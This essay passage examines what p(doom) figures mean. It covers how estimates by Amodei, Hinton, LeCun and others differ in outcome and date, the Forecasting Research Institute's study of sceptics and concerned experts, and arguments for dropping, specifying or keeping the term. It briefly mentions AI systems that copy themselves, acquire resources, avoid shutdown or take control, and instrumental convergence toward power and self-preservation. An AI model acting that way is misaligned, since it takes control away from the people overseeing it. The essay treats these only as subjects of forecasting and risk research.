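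On September 17, 2025, Axios' chief executive asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said "I really hate that term," then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". He was presumably speaking loosely, but because the two figures add up to 100%, they must also cover mediocre futures. His answer leaves unclear whether, say, permanent mass unemployment without any deaths would count as going really badly.

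Writers filled the gap in different ways. Windows Central wrote of a 25% chance of AI "dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* included threats to societal systems and badly misused AI, which is closer to what he said. Ronacher, who had only Wikipedia's range of 10–25%, took it as the chance of "something bad happening". (Wikipedia dates that range to September 2025, when Amodei actually said 25%. The range is from 2023.)

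When Axios cited Amodei's figure again in September 2026, it quoted him exactly but put the quote just after Hinton's figure for extinction, as further evidence that leading people in AI shared Hubinger's view. A reader of that list would naturally assume that Amodei was the most worried of them about extinction.

### Who is more worried than whom

We can sometimes tell which of two people is more worried even when their figures are for different outcomes. Suppose Anna gives 30% to a narrow outcome and Ben gives 10% to a broad one that includes it. Anna must give the broad outcome at least 30%, and Ben can give the narrow one at most 10%, so Anna is more worried about both. But if Anna had said 5%, we couldn't tell who was more worried, because she might give the broad outcome 6% or 60%.

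By this test, Buterin is more worried than LeCun, because he gives at least a 9% chance to extinction by 2050, a narrower outcome than extinction at any time, which LeCun estimates. Christiano in 2023 was more worried than Amodei in 2025, since a future that humanity has irreversibly messed up surely counts as going really badly. By the same argument, Yampolskiy is more worried than Amodei.

The test can't rank Hinton against Amodei. Hinton's figure is lower than Amodei's 25%, but it covers only a takeover, which is one of the ways things could go really badly. If Hinton gave another 15% to disasters in which people misuse AI, he would be above Amodei on the broader question. PauseAI places him above Amodei based on a different remark, that good outcomes for humanity were "Kinda 50-50". Scribner's figures place him below.

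Bengio's and Hinton's figures are also hard to compare, because Bengio's 20% includes people turning AI against humanity, while Hinton's range is for AI taking over by itself. Musk's and Hinton's figures probably estimate the same outcome, since Hinton said he was in the "unfortunate position" of agreeing with Musk, but this assumes he understood Musk correctly.

Strictly, we can't use the test to rank the two ends of the list either. LeCun's asteroid comparison is about extinction, while Yampolskiy's estimate is for existential catastrophe, a broader category, so LeCun could in principle expect an AI takeover in which nobody dies. But other evidence rules this out. According to TechSpot, he called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

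Musk, Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all give figures between 10% and 25%, but they might well disagree more if they used the same definitions. If Amodei's 25% turned out to be 5% for extinction and 20% for milder disasters, he would be much less worried about extinction than Hubinger is.

### An economic model built on a list

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk of catastrophe a planner who cares about human welfare should accept in return for the growth that advanced AI could bring. They break p(doom) into four probabilities. The first, p₁, is that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives. The others are that it then takes over (p₂), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p₃), and that, if they aren't, it later can't be corrected when something goes wrong (p₄). Together these give

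p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

They then choose values that roughly reproduce the figures on PauseAI's list. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives about 19%, which they match to Bengio's 20%. For Amodei, they assume that such AI is certain to arrive, with a 30% chance of takeover, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance that it can't be corrected. This also gives about 20%. They say these values are illustrations that nobody should attribute to the people named.

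The exercise shows that similar p(doom) figures can rest on very different estimates. If the AI did arrive, the forecaster with four 50% estimates would have to raise her p(doom) from 19% to 37.5%, while the one who was already certain it would arrive would stay at about 20%.

Growiec and Prettner's set of figures is less reliable as a summary of what the eight people think. They model only AI takeover and say they leave out misuse, but Bengio's 20% includes it. They put Hinton at 50%, which seems to come from his "Kinda 50-50" remark. That remark was about good outcomes, so the other half would include every outcome that isn't good, whereas doom in their model means extinction or permanent disempowerment. They give LeCun's figure as "a confident 0%" in their text and under 0.01% in their table. They also make two common mistakes about Ord's one in six, calling it a probability of extinction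 and ending its window in 2100.

These slips barely weaken the paper's argument, because it doesn't depend on any one person's figure. Growiec and Prettner conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify spending far more on AI safety.

### Same question, different answers

People sometimes disagree even when they answer the same question. Nate Soares worked through Carlsmith's model in 2021 and gave a 77% probability of existential catastrophe by 2070, according to AI Impacts. That was about 15 times Carlsmith's own figure at the time, 5%, although both estimates used the same outcome, cause, date and list of premises.

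The most careful study of such a disagreement is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024 as a follow-up to its 2022 tournament. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The concerned group were all experts, recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community.

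For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined such a catastrophe precisely, as either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below a million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

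| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Any of several severe outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

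During the discussions, the ratio between the two groups' estimates fell from 250 to about 167, but not all of that change came from the sceptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three had changed their forecast of how society would respond.

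Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would reduce the disagreement between the two groups. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, so even the evidence that both sides considered most relevant would probably leave them almost as far apart.

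### A thousand years and milder disasters

The groups' medians were much closer on the last question in the table, at 40% and 30%. That question covered the next thousand years and included extinction, a halving of the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

Because the question changed both the period and the outcomes, the answers don't show which change closed the gap. If the sceptics' 30% were a steady risk over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe in that period. So they must expect most of the danger to come long after 2100, or to come from disasters milder than the ones in the first question. Their date of 2450 for AI becoming the main force in the world fits the first explanation.

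The sceptics' answers to the two questions differ by a factor of 250, as much as the two groups differed from each other at the start. A sceptic asked for a p(doom) without a definition could honestly say 30% or 0.12%. The concerned group's answer only doubles, from 20% to 40%, because they expect most of the danger this century. A shared definition would therefore matter most for interpreting low figures. It would stop people from mistaking a sceptic's 30% for agreement with the concerned group, but it would not narrow the gap between 0.12% and 20%, because those answers already use the same definition.

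The two groups also disagreed less about what to do than one would expect from their estimates. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

### What the disagreement is about

The sceptics and the concerned group both expected very capable AI this century. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of this disagreement to different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents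 after humans arrived.

The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* debated on the Effective Altruism Forum whether this was a flaw. One suggested that the group's position requires such arguments, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it will happen, while a sceptic can just point out that it never has. Another accepted this but thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that doesn't persuade people selected for accurate forecasting probably isn't good enough. This is a fair point against confidence in a 20% estimate. It would be stronger if superforecasters had a good record on AI, but they underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament.

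Differences in values seem to explain little of the gap. The study's definition mostly counted people and economic output, so it would have hidden many moral disagreements. But *Why They Disagree* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from public debate, using an algorithm to extract the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. The two groups differed mainly about causes, forecasts, and what intelligence and control are. Disputes about what counts as a good future, such as the solar system example, therefore seem to be a minor source of disagreement about AI, although they can still change a p(doom) figure a lot.

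### Who has heard the arguments

Another possible explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 took his survey. He asked how well they knew certain terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI risk.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as power and self-preservation. Among respondents who were fairly familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

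Field found that respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. People in the first cluster knew less about AI safety, and he suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than real disagreement. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people in both clusters must take the subject seriously.

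People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. The worry may also have come before the knowledge, since people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety or make a career of it. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, and people who cared about the topic were probably more likely to answer.

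Field also tested whether reading would change people's minds by randomly giving them one of three warnings about advanced technology or, for comparison, a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Their opinions hardly changed. With only 87 people left, or about 22 for each text, he could easily have missed a small effect, and a few minutes of reading doesn't teach someone a field. But the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could summarise the other side's arguments well, and their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

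## Whether to drop, specify or keep the term

The sceptics and the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study had a written definition, so they could find out how much they disagreed. People who exchange p(doom) figures on X or at parties rarely have one. Some critics would therefore drop the term. Others would keep it despite its faults, or ask for several well-defined figures instead of one.

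### King's case for dropping it

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King (2024) argues against using the term because it is ambiguous, unpersuasive, and divides people into camps. He attributes the division to the term having become a shibboleth for people worried about existential risk.

He points out that the meaning of "doom" also determines which arguments are relevant. If it means that AI kills everyone within ten years, a sceptic can reply that language models will never become AGI. If it means that everyone dies soon after someone builds superintelligence, that reply is irrelevant, and the question is how hard superintelligence is to align. Two people who use different definitions without noticing can end up refuting claims that neither of them made.

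King argues that most people find both explicit probabilities and extinction by AI strange, so hearing them together makes it easier to dismiss both. Campaigners warned the public about nuclear war and climate change without first having to defend a theory of probability. King would get people used to numbers on harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party tonight. For a general audience, *Stop talking about p(doom)* recommends sentences like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

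One reader objected that this invites the reply that every technology is risky and humanity is still here, which nobody can answer without using probabilities. King responded that at least the other person would then have been the one to bring up probabilities.

Events in September 2026 provided a rough test of King's prediction. Coxon's phrase "gambling with our lives" was almost King's wording, and his post reached a huge audience without giving a probability. Hubinger's number got politicians' attention but also prompted articles attacking it. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, objects to people presenting subjective hunches as objective statistics. These reactions fit King's prediction, though one episode can't show which message persuaded more people.

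### Asking what changed someone's mind

The LessWrong writer who calls p(doom) a dumb meme doesn't mind vague language, because someone who hears "I'm worried about AI" knows that they have learned little and can ask for more. If they hear "40%" instead, they may think they have learned something exact. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter imagined two people at a party who each have some numbers in mind and are aware that they know nothing about the other's. They tell each other their averages. Both say seven, and they conclude that they agree, although the two sets of numbers may have nothing in common.

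The writer would rather hear about evidence, expressed as a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Gloomer, the writer's invented pessimist, moved from odds of 99 to 1 on extinction to 9 to 1 after learning of an alignment technique that is 11 times more probable if humanity survives:

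99/1 × 1/11 = 9/1

His p(doom) is still 90%, which sounds bleak, but he has found evidence against doom with a likelihood ratio of 11 to 1. Suppose a listener hadn't heard of the technique but trusts his judgement of it. If her p(doom) was 50%, the same evidence lowers it to about 8%, or odds of 1 to 11. If it was 10%, the evidence lowers it to 1%. If he had told her only his 90% figure, she would probably have become more worried.

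People who disagree about the overall probability can also agree on how much a piece of evidence changes it. Another LessWrong writer compares this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Two people who learn that the first digit is 3 can agree that the combination is now ten times easier to guess, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

But a likelihood ratio, like a total probability, needs a defined outcome. The technique might be 11 to 1 evidence against extinction by misaligned AI and no evidence about a coup. One LessWrong critic has a different complaint, that people greet each research result with "p(doom) is down" or "p(doom) is up" and the reason gets lost as the news spreads. The critic contrasts this with the board game go, in which a good player thinks first about which stones are under threat and only then about the chance of winning.

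Yudkowsky, who also dislikes the term, would instead ask people what minimum policy they think is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. This question focuses on what people can do, but it is also ambiguous. Commenters asked whose policy he meant and how low the risk would have to fall before a policy counted as preventing extinction. One compared it to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France.

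### What a rough answer is good for

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and regularly asks guests for their p(doom), agrees that arguing over 30% versus 70% would be a waste of time. He defends the question because more than a third of his guests don't give a figure between 10% and 90%; they either give one like 0.1% or get stuck on what such a probability means. He thinks the answer may contain only about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question, but he considers it the best bit to start with because opinions on policy often follow from it.

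His main example is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate about whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark, an MIT professor who favours a ban, said that without regulation humans were over 90% likely to lose control. Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan and opposes a ban, put his p(doom) at "0.01% or something like that".

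The gap would remain wide even if both figures were very imprecise. If each man's odds are off by a factor of ten and the correction brings them closer together, Ball's figure becomes 0.1% and Tegmark's about 47%. Shapira made a tenfold error of this kind when he summarized Ball's figure as 0.1%, and it did not affect his point.

But the two men were estimating different things. Ball's figure was for AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark's was for loss of control, with or without deaths. Tegmark also asked whether a permanent tyranny like the one in *1984* would count, and nobody answered him. Ball later said that a state run by a few people, with a large underclass with little practical agency, seemed "very likely" to him. If he expects such a state to be permanent, and doom includes permanent dictatorship, his p(doom) is far above 0.01%.

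This weakens the claim that policy follows from p(doom). Ball opposes licensing AI partly because he thinks it would make that kind of state more likely, so he too has a catastrophe in mind. Tegmark called himself quite optimistic because he expects China, and perhaps the United States, to prevent a race to uncontrolled superintelligence. His 90% is for a world without regulation, so his overall figure must be lower. On another episode, Shapira and a guest discussed policies that make sense at every level of p(doom).

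*In partial defence of p(doom)* describes a more practical use, in which the author asks people who work at AI companies for their figure to decide what to talk about. With someone who says 80%, the author discusses what a person in that job should do. With someone who says less than 1%, the author explains the arguments, assuming that the person probably doesn't know them. Asking is sensible, but the assumption is risky, because the sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study knew the arguments well and still gave 0.12%. The author concedes that the number is of little use when both people know the basics, and doesn't think the phrase is worth spreading.

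Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues for spreading the term. He told the critic who calls it a dumb meme that it is catchy enough to get people thinking about existential risk, which they otherwise ignore. He also asked whether prediction markets on elections were bad too. The critic agreed that the phrase gets some people thinking about the risk, but replied that "AI 2027" and METR's graph of AI progress also attracted attention and were more informative. Election markets are a poor comparison because they specify an event and a date and pay out on the result, whereas a p(doom) given in conversation usually does none of these things.

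Other defenders say that the alternatives are no clearer. One commenter described safety researchers who seem so cheerful that people take them for optimists, though some of them expect everyone to die. They say "high" when asked how high the risk is, but a climate scientist says the same about climate change. According to the commenter, asking for their p(doom) usually reveals what they think, even if they complain about the term first. This is a good argument against replacing numbers with words, since "high" could mean 5% or 80%, but it doesn't show that the number has to be the probability of an undefined "doom".

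### A model question and answer

Hubinger's figures show why a single number is not enough. Wright reports that Hubinger, before his September post, had put the chance of existential risk from AI at around 80%. His later figure, "over 10%", is a lower bound and covers only extinction within ten years, so he may not have changed his mind, though readers who saw only the two numbers might conclude that he had become much more hopeful.

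The remedy is to ask for several numbers, each with an outcome, a date, a rule about causes and an assumption about policy. A question of this kind might read:

> What is the probability that, by the end of 2050, (a) no human is alive; (b) at least a tenth of humanity has died within a five-year period; (c) people survive, but no group of humans can switch off the AI systems that run most of the world's armed forces and power grids? Count an event only if it would not have happened with the AI systems of 2026. Answer first assuming that neither the United States nor China caps the size of AI training runs before the event happens or 2050 ends. Then answer without that assumption. Ignore what you know of other people's estimates.

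The words "before the event happens" are needed because a catastrophe in 2035 would probably lead to new laws in 2036. Without those words, the new laws would break the forecast's assumption and void the forecast, even though it had come true.

An invented forecaster gives this answer:

| Outcome | If neither country sets a maximum | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| (a) No human is alive | 12% | 8% |
| (b) At least a tenth of humanity has died | 20% | 14% |
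| (c) People survive without control | 15% | 11% |

She also puts the chance that neither country sets a maximum at 60%. If either does, her figures are 2%, 5% and 5%. She worries mainly because nobody knows how to check the aims of a system much smarter than its testers. A convincing way to do so would halve her estimate for (a).

The p(doom) a reader takes from her answer depends on which outcomes they count as doom. Someone who counts only extinction can take 8%. Someone who also counts loss of control can add (a) and (c), since they can't both happen, and get 19%, or 27% if neither country sets a maximum.

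Two readers checking the answer in 2051 should have little trouble agreeing on whether a tenth of humanity had died. They could easily disagree about the cause if terrorists had killed those people with a pathogen made using a chatbot from 2040, because one reader might think a chatbot from 2026 would have been enough. The organisers could name a panel of judges in advance. They could instead count only disasters that AI systems carry out without anyone ordering them to, but this would leave out much of the risk.

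Outcome (c) is harder to check. If nobody had tried to switch the systems off, the two readers could disagree about whether people would succeed. Only an attempt would settle it, and a government that depended on those systems for its defence would be unlikely to allow one.

Even if the readers agreed on every event, they wouldn't know whether the forecaster's percentages were right. If someone gives each of a hundred unrelated events a 14% chance, about 14 should happen, but (b) is only one event. And if China had set a maximum in 2031, before any of the events, nobody could score the forecaster's first column.

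### Forecasts that nobody can settle

In 1662 the merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts his figure with p(doom) because anyone could repeat his calculation from the same records. Better wording helps somewhat with (b) but not with (a), because extinction would leave nobody to score the forecast. Harford makes a similar point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock's usual remedy for vague forecasts, which is to define the event, set a deadline and wait.

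Forecasters can instead ask about earlier events, which people can check within their lifetimes. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 AI experts and three superforecasters helped produce 75 forecasting questions, chosen for how informative the answers would be about AI risk. However, even the best questions in Rosenberg and colleagues' study would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

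An evaluative outcome has a different problem, which is that people with different values can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it happened. Suppose the model question had a part (d), an event that destroys most of the value of humanity's future. In 2051, two readers might be living comfortably in a solar system that AI systems had left to humans. They could know exactly what those systems were doing elsewhere and still disagree about whether (d) had happened, and waiting another thousand years wouldn't settle it.

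### Conversation, surveys and policy

The case for keeping the term is strongest in conversation, where people won't recite the model question. "What's your p(doom)?" works well enough there if the next question is "Of what, and by when?" People with no considered answer can decline, as the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda did when an interviewer asked for his. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes his reasons. He wasn't very sure of his answer, and he thought that routinely asking people for quick figures makes the figures seem more important than they are.

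King's advice suits speeches and newspaper articles, where the audience can't ask a follow-up question. A speaker can say that AI might kill everyone and explain why. If the speaker wants to give a number, "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2036" is only a few words longer than "a p(doom) of 10%".

Surveys have room for definitions, which can't be added once people have answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) shows how detailed the questions can be. The AI models behind the dashboard make new forecasts every week and also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. It is still unclear whether AI models are good at such conditional questions. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) lists this among the problems that remain now that the models match the best humans on ordinary questions. Even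 a carefully defined figure can be compared with one that isn't comparable. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it contrasted Amodei's undated and undefined 25% with its expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

Policy analysis needs conditional figures most of all, because an official has to compare what happens with a law to what happens without it. The invented forecaster's overall 8% for extinction can't be used for that comparison. Her estimates of 12% without a limit and 2% with one show that she thinks the limit would prevent most of the risk.

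Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, would object even to separate figures. He draws on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that putting numbers on a risk turns a political decision into a technical one and shuts out non-experts. He also cites Daniel Sarewitz's view that scientists who are motivated to disagree will always find more to dispute, so no side's forecast ever settles the matter. Separate figures partly address Jasanoff's concern, because a voter who cares more about self-government than the forecaster does can give (c) more weight. They don't address Sarewitz's, and a government that waits for forecasters to agree may act too late.
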